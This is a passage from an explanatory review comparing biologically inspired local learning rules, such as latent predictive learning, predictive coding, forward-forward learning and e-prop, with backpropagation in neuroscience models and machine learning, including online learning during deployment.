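Rao and Ballard used still images, so their network predicted one part of a picture from the rest. In *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, Halvagal and Zenke (2023) developed latent predictive learning, a rule that learns from change over time. Each unit in effect predicts that its own activity will stay the same. When a dog runs past, its image on the retina changes constantly, so a unit whose activity stays steady throughout may represent something lasting, such as the animal's identity.

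Unfortunately, a unit can also keep its activity steady by ignoring its inputs. If all its weights are zero, its activity is always zero and every prediction is correct. This failure, called collapse, is the one that CLAPP prevents with its eye-movement signal. Halvagal and Zenke instead add a Hebbian term that keeps the activity varied. For a unit whose activity z is the weighted sum of its inputs, the change in the weight of input i at each step is:

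Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ[−(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) + (λ/σ²)(zₜ − z̄)]

The first term in the brackets opposes any change in activity. The second, the Hebbian term, strengthens active inputs when the unit's activity is above its running average z̄ and weakens them when it is below, which spreads the responses out. σ² is the variance of the unit's recent activity, and λ sets the strength of the Hebbian term.

Averaging over many steps makes the balance easier to see. If the inputs are independent of one another and average zero, the average change in each weight is:

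ηVᵢwᵢ[λ/σ² − (1 − ρᵢ)]

Vᵢ is the variance of the input, and ρᵢ is the input's correlation with its own previous value, which is close to 1 for a slowly changing input and 0 for one that varies at random. Without the Hebbian term, only −(1 − ρᵢ) remains in the brackets, so every weight shrinks towards zero. The Hebbian term prevents this collapse because λ/σ² becomes very large as the variance of the activity approaches zero. Dividing by σ² also prevents runaway growth, because the Hebbian term weakens as the variance rises.

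Suppose λ is 1 and the unit has two inputs. One carries the identity of an object and has a correlation of 0.9. The other is random noise with four times the variance. At first both weights grow, and the noise weight grows faster because the noise has more variance. Once σ² exceeds 1, the bracket for the noise becomes negative and its weight shrinks. The identity weight grows until σ² reaches 10. By then the unit responds only to identity, whereas a purely Hebbian rule would have favoured the noise.

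Halvagal and Zenke ran a similar test, with points from two clusters and noise at right angles to the line between them. Successive points usually came from the same cluster. The unit learned to tell the clusters apart over a wide range of noise levels. When they removed the predictive term, the unit responded to the noise instead of the clusters once the noise was strong enough. Removing the Hebbian term made its activity fall to zero.

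They then applied the rule separately to each layer of an image-recognition network, without passing errors between layers. In place of successive views of an object, they used pairs of differently cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of a photograph. A third term discouraged units in a layer from duplicating one another. After training, a simple classifier identified the object from the network's output in 63.2% of images, compared with 31.6% from the raw pixels. Without the predictive term, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Without the third term, the units stayed active but nearly all their activity varied together, as if the layer had a single feature. Backpropagation through the whole network, with the same objective, was more accurate than training each layer separately, reaching 72.5%.

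The image network was less local than the equation suggests. It calculated means and variances over a whole batch of images, and accuracy fell when Halvagal and Zenke used values from earlier batches, as an online rule would have to. On these photographs, the results were also no better than raw pixels unless the layers averaged each feature across the whole image before learning.

The most direct comparison with the cortex uses an earlier experiment by Li and DiCarlo. A monkey moved its eyes towards objects that appeared away from the centre of its gaze. At one location, the experimenters swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, gradually lost or even reversed their preference between the two objects, but only at that location. In Halvagal and Zenke's network, as in the monkey, responses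 to the preferred object fell and responses to the other rose, while preferences between objects that had not been swapped stayed the same.

This is a good test because it compares changes during learning, but other rules could probably pass it. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* describes a model that links successive views of an object through a short-term memory trace. *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations* links successive views by having higher areas make slowly changing predictions. A model should confuse the swapped objects if its rule associates what a neuron receives just before and just after an eye movement. A model trained with CLAPP might not, since the simplest form of CLAPP makes activity after an eye movement less similar to the activity before it. The experiment therefore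 seems more useful for testing CLAPP than for choosing among the other rules.

### Replay that reflects past probabilities

The cortex remains active without any stimulus, and some of this activity resembles responses to past stimuli. In the ferret visual cortex, spontaneous activity gradually comes to resemble a mixture of the responses to natural scenes. One interpretation is that the cortex replays each pattern about as often as it expects the corresponding event. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* (Asabuki and Fukai, 2025) tested whether a predictive rule could produce such replay.

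Their first network has 500 neurons that fire random spikes at rates that depend on their voltages. Every neuron receives one set of connections from the input and others from within the network. Each set separately learns to predict the neuron's firing rate:

Δw = (η/m)(1 − p/m)(f − p)x

Here f is the actual firing rate, p is the rate that one set of connections predicts, m is the maximum rate of 50 spikes per second, and x is the activity of the sending neuron. If f is 30 and p is 20, the weight rises by 0.12ηx. The rule resembles Urbanczik and Senn's. Once the connections within the network can predict the firing that the input causes, they can produce similar firing without it.

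Collapse is a danger here too, because a neuron that never fires is easy to predict. The model prevents it by adjusting each neuron's excitability according to its highest voltage over roughly the past ten seconds, so a neuron that has been quiet becomes easier to excite. Asabuki and Fukai acknowledge that there is no direct experimental evidence for this process.

They trained the network on five patterns, one of which appeared more often than the others, and then removed the input. The groups of neurons that had come to represent the patterns still became active. The total activity of the frequent pattern's group, relative to the others, closely matched how often that pattern had appeared. With two patterns that appeared 30% and 70% of the time, the total strengths of the excitatory connections within the two groups were in about the same proportion. The network therefore stored the probabilities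 mainly in the connections within each group.

Connections in this network could switch between excitation and inhibition, unlike real synapses. A second version, with 500 excitatory and 500 inhibitory neurons, also learned the probabilities. It needed two inhibitory pathways, one acting mostly within groups and the other providing most of the inhibition between them. With only one pathway, it rarely learned all the patterns.

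Asabuki and Fukai's main quantitative comparison is with behaviour, although their paper's title refers to "cortical-like replay". In an earlier experiment, monkeys judged whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. When 80% of the movements were to the right, the monkeys chose right more often, especially when the motion was unclear. Asabuki and Fukai trained their network on the same proportions and treated the share of activity in the group for rightward motion as the probability of choosing right. These probabilities closely matched the monkeys' choices without any curve fitting.

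This match is impressive because the model was not fitted to the choices, but the comparison assumes that choices directly reflect the balance of activity. Asabuki and Fukai also accept that biased signals from higher areas could explain the behaviour. The network does not replay patterns in a fixed order, even after training on a fixed sequence, so it does not yet explain the timed replay that Liu and Buonomano found in slices.

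### Object categories from video

In *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar*, O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network could learn object categories just by predicting what it would see next. Their model uses an earlier version of O'Reilly's thalamic circuit. They use "prediction" only to mean anticipating the future and object to its broader use in work such as Rao and Ballard's.

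The researchers showed the network short films of 156 three-dimensional objects from 20 categories, such as cars, staplers and traffic cones. In each film, an object moved and rotated at random over eight frames, one per 100 ms cycle. The simulated eyes also jumped every second frame, and the network received a copy of the command that moved them. It received no category labels and learned only from the difference between the activity it predicted in the primary visual cortex and the activity that the next frame produced.

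Collapse is less of a problem in this design because the target comes from the image, so a constant prediction would be wrong whenever the object moved. Halvagal and Zenke prefer to have neurons predict their own activity, since they see little experimental support for errors computed at the level of the sensory input. Their approach avoids reconstructing the input but requires a way to prevent collapse.

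After training, the part of O'Reilly's network that corresponds to the inferotemporal cortex grouped the objects by overall shape. The groups matched people's judgements of which objects were similar and broadly agreed with recordings from primates. Two comparison networks, trained by backpropagation to predict images, did not learn categories that went beyond visual similarity in the input.

The difference in this comparison more likely comes from the model's wiring than from its biological learning rule, because the rule is itself an approximation to backpropagation. O'Reilly and colleagues chose the wiring after an extensive search, guided by both anatomy and what worked, and found that the most successful designs resembled the known pathways of the visual cortex. That resemblance is evidence about the anatomy, but the search makes the model's match with human judgements a less independent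 test of the learning rule.

### How the models compare

| Model | Size | Realism of neurons | Fitted parameters | Prediction tested later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Ballard | 224 units to represent images, plus error and feedback units | Activity levels only | None for the cat data; a few hand-set constants | Suppression by feedback, with support from Harrison and colleagues |
| O’Reilly and colleagues | Many areas in two visual pathways | Simplified electrical equations, no separate dendrites | Wiring from an extensive search | Learning from changes in activity, with support from Jang and colleagues |
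| Halvagal and Zenke | A many-layered image network and a separate network of 125 spiking neurons | Activity levels in the first, spikes in the second | None for spike timing; a few constants for the strength of each term | No test reported |
| Asabuki and Fukai | 500 neurons, or 1,000 in the second version | Random spikes, with dendrites only implied | None for the monkeys' choices; several hand-set constants | No test reported |

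These models are more flexible than the number of fitted constants suggests, because much of their flexibility comes from the choice of wiring, training images and method of comparison, none of which is counted as a parameter. Greater realism has also meant smaller scale. Halvagal and Zenke's image network handles photographs but has no spikes, while their spiking network only had to pick out slowly changing signals from a handful of input groups.

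Experimenters later tested two predictions, both about parts of the models. Harrison and colleagues' result fits any account in which feedback suppresses predictable activity. Jang and colleagues' result fits any rule that subtracts one phase from another, whether the second phase comes from the senses or from a teacher.

Comparing trained networks with the adult cortex is even less decisive, because quite different ways of learning can evidently produce similar responses. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding* (Dora, Bohte and Pennartz, 2021) used a local predictive rule and found that units at higher levels were more selective for particular images, as neurons are. But Halvagal and Zenke note that networks trained by backpropagation on human labels also reproduce important features of cortical responses, even though no animal receives a label for everything it sees.

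Changes during learning should distinguish the rules better, especially when one rule contains a term that others lack. Halvagal and Zenke's spiking network reproduces the usual timing curve, as Saponati and Vinck's neuron does, but its Hebbian term weakens as the neuron's recent activity becomes more variable. Halvagal and Zenke therefore predict that a neuron that has long been quiet will show the usual curve, while one whose activity has fluctuated widely will show an inverted curve. Saponati and Vinck's rule has no variance term, so an experiment that varied a neuron's recent activity before measuring the curve could help distinguish the two rules.

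## How do local rules compare with backpropagation in machine learning?

Engineers judge a learning rule by the accuracy of the networks it trains and by the time, memory and energy it uses, whether or not the cortex learns the same way. On small image tasks, local rules now come close to backpropagation in accuracy and sometimes match it. They are usually slower on ordinary processors, and nobody has trained a language model of useful size with them.

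### Accuracy and depth

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared six variants of predictive coding with backpropagation on the same networks and images. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across a whole image. VGG-5, VGG-7 and VGG-9 have 5, 7 and 9 layers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly by the best predictive coding variant (PC) and the better of two versions of backpropagation (BP).

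| Network | CIFAR-10, PC | CIFAR-10, BP | CIFAR-100, PC | CIFAR-100, BP | Tiny ImageNet, PC | Tiny ImageNet, BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| VGG-7 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| VGG-9 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 60.7 | 65.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 29.5 | 72.3 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

With five layers, predictive coding did at least as well as backpropagation on all three sets of images, although it had an advantage because its result was the best of six variants and backpropagation's was the best of two. Backpropagation did best with the deepest network, but predictive coding did far worse with it. With ResNet-18, the gap between the two methods was more than 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

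Most of the best variants for the VGG networks used the weak nudge from equilibrium propagation. Centred nudging, which gave the highest CIFAR scores with five layers, alternates between nudging the output towards the correct answer and away from it. The two nudges produce errors in opposite directions, so the largest part of the approximation error cancels.

### Why deep predictive coding networks failed

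A predictive coding network carries the output error back to the early layers by settling, and the error can shrink at every layer. Suppose every weight in a long chain is 1, and the output error is 1 after the forward pass. If each settling step moves an activity by 0.1 times its slope, the last middle unit moves by 0.1 in the first step. Its error is then 0.1, so the unit before it moves by 0.01 in the second step, and the next one back moves by 0.001 in the third. If settling stops early, almost all the energy is still near the output and the early weights barely change.

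Pinchetti and colleagues measured how energy was distributed across a network with only three layers. With a step size of 0.01, the energy in the first hidden layer was about a million times smaller than in the last. A step size of 1 made the energies similar but gave much lower accuracy.

Complete settling would make all the errors in the chain equal, but it takes many steps because the energy is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Steps have to be small enough for the steepest direction, so progress along the flattest one is slow. The number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This ratio is about 32 with 8 middle units and about 6,700 with 128, so a chain 16 times as deep needs roughly 200 times as many steps. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found that the ratio also rises with the width of the network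 and during training.

They identified a second problem, which also affects backpropagation. Activity shrinks as it passes forward through a plain deep network with standard initial weights, but grows in a network with skip connections. If a network with skip connections is linear, each layer roughly doubles the average squared activity, so 128 layers multiply it by about 10³⁸. Networks trained by backpropagation usually avoid this by rescaling the activities at each layer, but this is hard to do when the activities must also settle.

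### Training deeper networks

μPC, the method of Innocenti and colleagues, keeps the predictive coding rule and changes how strongly each layer contributes. It multiplies the contribution of each hidden layer by 1/√(NL), where N is the width of the network and L is its depth. Each layer then adds only 1/L of the squared activity instead of doubling it. Over 128 layers the total grows by a factor of about (1 + 1/128)¹²⁸, or 2.7.

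With this change, they trained networks of up to 128 layers. Accuracy reached about 98% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after five passes through the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it reached about 89% in fewer than 15 passes. The best learning rates also carried over from small networks to large ones, which saves a lot of trial and error.

These results show that very deep predictive coding networks can train stably, but not that the depth was useful. In the earlier benchmark, networks with three hidden layers matched this accuracy on both tasks. μPC also doesn't remove the uneven curvature. It seems to work because the activities start closer to where they settle, but it still used as many settling steps as hidden layers. With a single step, accuracy fell as depth increased.

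Other methods change how the error travels through the network. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) adjusts how much each layer's error counts and also changes the weight update. According to a later comparison in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026), this line of work reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 70.9% on CIFAR-100. Backpropagation had scored 93.2% and 72.3% in the 2024 benchmark, so most of the gap on both datasets had closed within about a year.

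*Error Highways* (2026) adds the current output error directly to the hidden layers at every settling step and tests this on networks of 32 to 128 layers. The correction no longer shrinks with depth, but the method needs a path from the output to every hidden layer, so it is less local than ordinary predictive coding.

Adjusting the errors directly, and letting the activities follow, can cause the opposite problem, in which errors grow with depth. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) found that errors in a network that predicted in both directions grew from about 0.06 with two layers to about 100,000 with eight. Limiting the size of each update kept the errors small, even when the network stored its numbers with only four bits.

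### Replacing layers with settling time

Salvatori and Forasassi join a few layers into a loop instead of stacking many. In their circular network, published in November 2026, activity can pass through the same weights repeatedly while the network settles. A two-layer loop that runs for ten rounds acts like a stack of about 20 layers, but the error never has to travel far. They train the network by equilibrium propagation.

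Salvatori and Forasassi's best version scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and 72.4% on CIFAR-100 with 1.5 million weights. Its output is the average of two layers, so the error also reaches both directly. A version that takes its output from only one layer scored 91.4% and 70.5%. The same kind of network trained with exact gradients scored 91.8% and 70.8%. They therefore attribute the improvement to the architecture rather than the learning rule.

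On ImageNet32, a version of the 1,000-class ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the circular network reached 39.3%, compared with 39.2% with exact gradients. An ordinary five-layer network trained by equilibrium propagation reached 34.1%. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) applied equilibrium propagation to ImageNet, and *PotentialEP* (2026) used it to train image generators at the scale of CIFAR.

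Extra settling time can also help with hard problems. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, the circular network needed more rounds when the solution required a longer chain of deductions. A smaller version that repeatedly revised its answer solved 85.7% of puzzles in one attempt. It solved 99.3% when it attempted 1,024 copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and kept the answer with the highest confidence.

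### Forward-forward learning

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, published in 2022, needs neither settling nor a backward pass. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, such as an image paired with the wrong label. The strength of the response, called goodness (G), is often the sum of the layer's squared activities. The layer's loss is ln(1 + e^(θ−G)) for a real example and ln(1 + e^(G−θ)) for a false one, where θ is a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the goodness is 3, the loss is 0.31 for a real example and 1.31 for a false one.

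With a local rule, a layer can update as soon as it has computed its own activity. But local rules have persistently trailed backpropagation, and the gap grows with depth. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, propose two explanations. First, all the layers learn at once, so each has to adapt to inputs that the layers below keep changing, and the network can stop improving before it reaches the best solution. Second, layers can respond too similarly to different inputs. In the paper's mathematical model, the similarity between any two inputs approaches its maximum as depth increases, so later layers have less and less information to tell images apart. Backpropagation preserves more of the differences because it gives each example its own error from the output.

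Wu and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the error that the moving inputs cause. In one experiment, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, which suggests that this error does occur. Their convergence proof applies near the starting weights of very wide networks, so it may not describe long training runs.

Forward-forward experiments also remain small. In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reversed the objective so that mismatched images and labels produced more activity. Their network of five layers, with 700 units each, reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits. Backpropagation had reached 98.3% with three hidden layers of 128 units. The forward-forward network also has to try all ten labels with each image and choose the one that causes the least activity. Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to reproduce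 the brain's responses to surprise, so the lower accuracy matters less than it would in engineering.

### Searching for local rules automatically

People designed all of these rules, but a computer can also search for them. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, November 2026) builds on the fact that many classical rules are simple polynomials of activities and weights. The method gives each layer its own loss, a sum of many such terms, and searches for the best coefficient for each term.

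The method builds each term by multiplying up to four local quantities and summing over the units. For a layer with inputs xⱼ, outputs yᵢ and weights Wᵢⱼ, one term is ΣyᵢWᵢⱼxⱼ. If the layer adjusts its weights to increase this term while treating its outputs as fixed, each weight changes in proportion to yᵢxⱼ, which is Hebbian learning. In most of the experiments, a layer could also use quantities from the next layer. In a three-layer network, this gave 24 possible terms for the first layer, 40 for the second and 24 for the third.

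The search trains random networks for up to 500 steps with the current coefficients, and measures the loss on the whole task. It then calculates how each coefficient affected the loss and adjusts them all. After thousands of rounds, it produces a formula that can train new networks. Only the finished rule is local, because the search itself uses backpropagation through the entire training run.

Perin and colleagues used very small tasks. For classification and reconstruction, they took the middle row of pixels from each handwritten digit, which gives 28 numbers, and flipped the signs at random. A third task used whole digits and trained the network to represent two distorted versions of an image similarly. In all three, they searched for rules on the digits 0 to 4 and tested them on 5 to 9. They compared the rules with full backpropagation and with backpropagation that left the early layers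 at their random starting weights.

| Task | Loss with full backpropagation | Loss with discovered rule | Loss with early layers frozen | Share of the gap closed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 40% |
| Reconstruction | 1.27 | 1.90 | 3.35 | 70% |
| Matching distorted images | 5.50 | 17.11 | 22.47 | 32% |

The early layers therefore learned something useful in every task. In classification, accuracy was 67% with the discovered rule, 71% with full backpropagation and 63% with the first layer frozen. An older approach did slightly better than the discovered rule, at 68%. Its first layer extracted the directions in which the data varied most, which a known Hebbian rule can find, and backpropagation trained the other two layers.

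The formulas can be interpreted. In classification, the last layer mainly learns to raise the output for the correct label. The first layer's formula includes activities and weights from the second layer, and Perin and colleagues suggest that these terms may partly replace the backward pass. Because these terms sum signals from many connections, the rules are local to neighbouring layers rather than to a single synapse.

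Rules that gave every layer access to all later layers performed worse than rules limited to neighbouring layers, even though their list of terms included the ingredients of backpropagation. This suggests that the search is missing good rules that its list of terms could express. The classification rule also worked less well and less stably when the first layer had 32 units instead of 16. It is too early to say whether rules found on toy problems can train large networks.

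### Language modelling and scale

Salvatori and Forasassi also trained a small language model. It uses one block of a transformer, the design behind current language models, and passes activity through that block repeatedly. The model has 8.7 million weights and can process 128 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. The researchers trained one copy on 48.1 million tokens of simple children's stories and another on the same amount of text from Wikipedia.

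Salvatori and Forasassi measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The model scored 13.0 on the stories and 110.8 on Wikipedia. The same looped model trained with exact gradients scored 13.3 and 112.6, so the approximation did not worsen perplexity. But they did not compare the model with an ordinary transformer, which stacks many different blocks, so the result doesn't show that this design is competitive for language.

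Training also took a lot of computation for a model of this size. Ordinary settling after the nudge was too slow, so they replaced it with a more elaborate calculation that took 150 iterations per update for the stories and 400 for Wikipedia.

The 128-layer networks of Innocenti and colleagues were larger, with about 34 million weights if each layer had 512 units, but they only classified digits and clothing. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, over 46,000 times as many as the circular language model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, more than 300,000 times as many as the circular model was trained on. Results at the smaller scale provide little evidence about the larger one, especially since local rules have often matched backpropagation on small problems and fallen behind on bigger ones.

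### Time, memory and energy

The engineering advantages of local rules are mostly in hardware. Layers don't have to wait for a backward pass, so many could update at once, and less data would have to move around the chip. Forward-forward learning also saves memory, because it can discard a layer's activities once that layer has updated and passed them on. Predictive coding saves less memory, because every layer must keep its activities and errors while the network settles.

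So far the measured times favour backpropagation. Pinchetti and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on the same type of graphics processor:

| Network and data | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 1.8 s | 1.9 s |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-100 | 1.6 s | 5.3 s |
| VGG-7, Tiny ImageNet | 7.6 s | 54.6 s |

Part of the difference comes from the software, which processed the layers one after another even though they could in principle settle in parallel. The settling steps still have to happen in order. Al Mubasher and Awad add that current chips suit large batches of regular calculations but tend to run scattered local updates inefficiently. Comparisons on graphics processors may therefore understate how well local rules could perform on other hardware.

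An analogue circuit could settle physically, without a processor calculating each step. Salvatori and Forasassi suggest that a small looped circuit could take longer on harder inputs and learn by equilibrium propagation. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons, could also keep memory and computation close together. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues that predictive coding built directly into hardware would compute gradients faster than backpropagation.

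The energy savings in this work are projections. Perin and colleagues expect local rules to help where communication between layers is the bottleneck, and Salvatori and Forasassi describe what an analogue circuit could do in principle, but neither team measured electricity use. A fair measurement would count all the energy needed to reach the same accuracy, including the settling steps and any extra passes through the data. The predictive coding variants that match backpropagation exactly need at least as much computation, so any saving would have to come from operations that use less energy or from moving less data.

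*Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out that, when no target is present, a predictive coding network gives the same outputs as an ordinary network with the same weights. A developer could therefore train a network by backpropagation in a data centre and later adjust it by predictive coding on a small device.

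## Does learning during deployment need a local rule?

A developer can adjust a released network with either predictive coding or backpropagation. The argument for a local rule is that backpropagation is suited only to data centres, since it stores activities and needs a separate backward pass, and that AI products stay fixed after release because developers train them with backpropagation. If so, a good enough local rule would let these products learn during deployment.

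To learn during deployment, a system needs a training signal in the data it receives. It has to compute each update before the next input arrives, without waiting for a long sequence to end. It also has to cope with data that arrive in order, often with many similar examples in a row.

### Signal, cost and order

The training signal depends mainly on what the system is trying to predict, not on how errors travel through the network. A language model can learn from the next word of any text it reads, and a robot can compare what it expected with what happened. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) that responds to such mismatches while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected. Among local rules, CLAPP gets its signal from eye movements, while the delta rule still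 needs a teacher to supply the correct output. Many signals are also ambiguous. If a user stops replying, the last answer may have been perfect or useless, and neither backpropagation nor a local rule can resolve the ambiguity.

Backpropagation is efficient if the network has no loops. Learning from an input takes perhaps two or three times as much computation as answering it, and the network can discard its stored activities right after. Predictive coding usually takes longer because the network's activities have to settle. A rule such as CLAPP, which does not require settling, could be more efficient than both.

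Ordered data are hard for both kinds of rule. Developers usually shuffle their training data, but a deployed system cannot shuffle examples that have not arrived yet. Suppose a unit with one weight and a constant input of 1 learns by the delta rule with a step size of 0.1. It sees 50 examples with a target of 1 and then 50 with a target of 0. The weight rises to almost 1, then falls to about 0.005. The best single weight for all 100 examples is 0.5, and the unit would probably have ended near that value if the examples had been shuffled. For a one-layer network like this, the delta rule and backpropagation use the same formula, so the local rule has no advantage. In larger networks, the same drift towards recent data is one cause of catastrophic forgetting.

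The order of the inputs can also be useful. CLAPP depends on it because the rule assumes that neighbouring moments usually show the same object. But this dependence comes from CLAPP's objective, which a network could also learn by backpropagation.

### Remembering the past in a recurrent network

Backpropagation is difficult in recurrent networks because an error now may result from an input long ago. For example, suppose a single unit feeds back to itself, with activity hₜ = whₜ₋₁ + xₜ and w = 0.5. If the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, the activity is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. If the target at the third step is 1, the error (activity minus target) is −0.75.

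Backpropagation through time works backwards from this error. At the third step, the weight multiplied an activity of 0.5, so this step contributes −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375 to the slope. Passing the error back through the weight gives −0.375 at the second step, where the weight multiplied an activity of 1. This step contributes another −0.375, so the total slope is −0.75. The calculation needs both earlier activities, so the network has to store them.

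Real-time recurrent learning gets the same answer without the record. For this unit, its running estimate of the weight's effect on the present activity, called the sensitivity s, follows a simple formula:

sₜ = hₜ₋₁ + wsₜ₋₁

The sensitivity is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second and third. Multiplying it by the error gives −0.75 again.

The network can now change its weight immediately, but this makes the sensitivity slightly wrong. If w rises to 0.6, the stored sensitivity is still 1, while a network that had used 0.6 from the start would have a sensitivity of 1.2. Changing the weight in small steps limits this error. Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, warn that frequent updates can make the sensitivities stale in this way.

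The larger problem is the number of sensitivities, which is about a billion for a fully connected network of 1,000 units. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) explains that updating them takes about n⁴ operations per step for n units. For 1,000 units, that is about a trillion operations, compared with about a million to run the network. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) concludes that the memory needed is enough to rule the method out for all but the smallest models.

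Backpropagation through time stores only 1,000 activities per step for this network, but the stored record grows with every step. At 100 steps per second, it would reach a billion numbers in just under three hours, so engineers usually cut the record off after a fixed number of steps. The network can then update regularly, but it cannot assign credit to anything older than the cut-off.

E-prop, which Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, derived from the exact gradient, keeps about one number per connection, or a million for 1,000 units. At every step it changes each weight in proportion to the product of two factors:

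Δw = −ηLe

The eligibility trace e measures how the weight has affected the receiving neuron through that neuron's own internal state. The learning signal L measures how the neuron's firing affects the loss. With the correct L, the weight changes would add up to the exact gradient. But the correct L depends on the future, because a spike may also alter what other neurons do later. E-prop therefore sends only the current output errors to each neuron, through feedback weights that can match the output weights or be random, as in feedback alignment. The rule is local in time, but each neuron needs its own learning signal, so broadcasting the same signal to every neuron is not enough.

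The approximation fails when a neuron affects the output only by exciting a second neuron, because matched feedback then gives the first neuron no learning signal. Bellec and colleagues tested this by inserting extra layers between the recurrent network and the output. Backpropagation through time still learned the task, but e-prop with matched feedback did not. Random feedback reaches such neurons, though Bellec and colleagues expect it to fall behind in deep networks on difficult image tasks.

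E-prop does well when the neurons have long memories. In one simulated task, based on experiments with rodents, the network received cues from the left and right during the first 1,050 ms of a 2,250 ms trial. It had to decide which side had given more cues, and it received an error signal only in the last 150 ms. Some of its neurons had firing thresholds that changed slowly with their recent activity, which made the eligibility traces persist across the gap. E-prop needed somewhat more training than backpropagation through time but reached the same performance. It also came close to backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds.

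A network trained with e-prop also learned two Atari games from rewards while seeing only the current frame. Earlier methods broke up the order of the data by replaying stored experience or running many copies of the player in parallel. Bellec and colleagues used one player and no replay. E-prop made each update possible without a stored history, but to keep learning stable they had to start with short episodes and gradually lengthen them while lowering the learning rate.

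Redesigning the network can achieve the same saving without the approximation. Irie and colleagues used a layer in which each unit feeds back only to itself. A weight then affects only the unit it leads into, so real-time recurrent learning needs to track only one sensitivity per weight and stays exact. On two memory tasks in a simulated 3D world, their system, trained on fewer than 1.2 billion frames, matched or beat well-known systems trained on 10 billion. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses another kind of unit and also keeps memory and computation roughly proportional to the number of weights.

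| Method, with 1,000 recurrent units | Numbers stored to assign credit | Operations per step | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 1,000 for every past step | About a million each way | Exact |
| The same, cut off after 100 steps | 100,000 | About a million each way | Omits older causes |
| Real-time recurrent learning | About a billion | About a trillion | Exact if weights change slowly |
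| E-prop | About a million | About a million | Approximate |
| Real-time recurrent learning, units feeding back only to themselves | About a million | About a million | Exact for one layer, if weights change slowly |

The redesigned network cannot solve some problems that a fully connected one can, and it needs more computation again if several recurrent layers are stacked. But it shows that local sensitivities matter for learning from a stream, while the error signal need not be local. Each sensitivity now involves only the two ends of its own connection, so it is in effect an eligibility trace. The error can still reach the unit by ordinary backpropagation from the output at the same time step.

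### Settling while the input moves

Some local rules are less suited to a stream of inputs than backpropagation is, because they cannot learn from an input until the network has settled. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta, 2026) describes one such rule. Its weight changes are Hebbian and use only current activity, but for every input the algorithm first runs the network until its activities stop changing.

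Video at 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms per frame. A processor that needs 100 settling steps has a third of a millisecond to update all the layers in each step. A brain circuit has a similar problem, since neurons that take about 10 ms to respond can do so only about three times per frame. If the picture changes before the network settles, the weight changes combine the error from one frame with activity from another.

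Successive frames are usually alike, so a network can save time by starting from where it last settled. In the two-weight chain from the discussion of predictive coding, with an input and target of 1, the middle activity starts at 0.5 and settles at 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. If the next frame raises the input to 1.04 and the weights have hardly changed, the activity should settle at 0.76. A network that starts from a new forward pass begins at 0.52 and needs 15 steps to get within 0.01 of that value. A network that keeps its old activity needs no steps, because 0.75 is already within 0.01.

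*Efficient Online Learning with Predictive Coding Networks* (Masoum Zadeh-Jousdani, Hajizada and Hüllermeier, 2025) tested this idea on COIL-20, a set of image sequences showing 20 objects. The network computed new predictions for each frame but restored the settled activities from the previous frame. With 50 settling steps per frame, it was more accurate than an ordinary predictive coding network with 100. It also made about 10% fewer weight updates than backpropagation, not counting changes of exactly zero.

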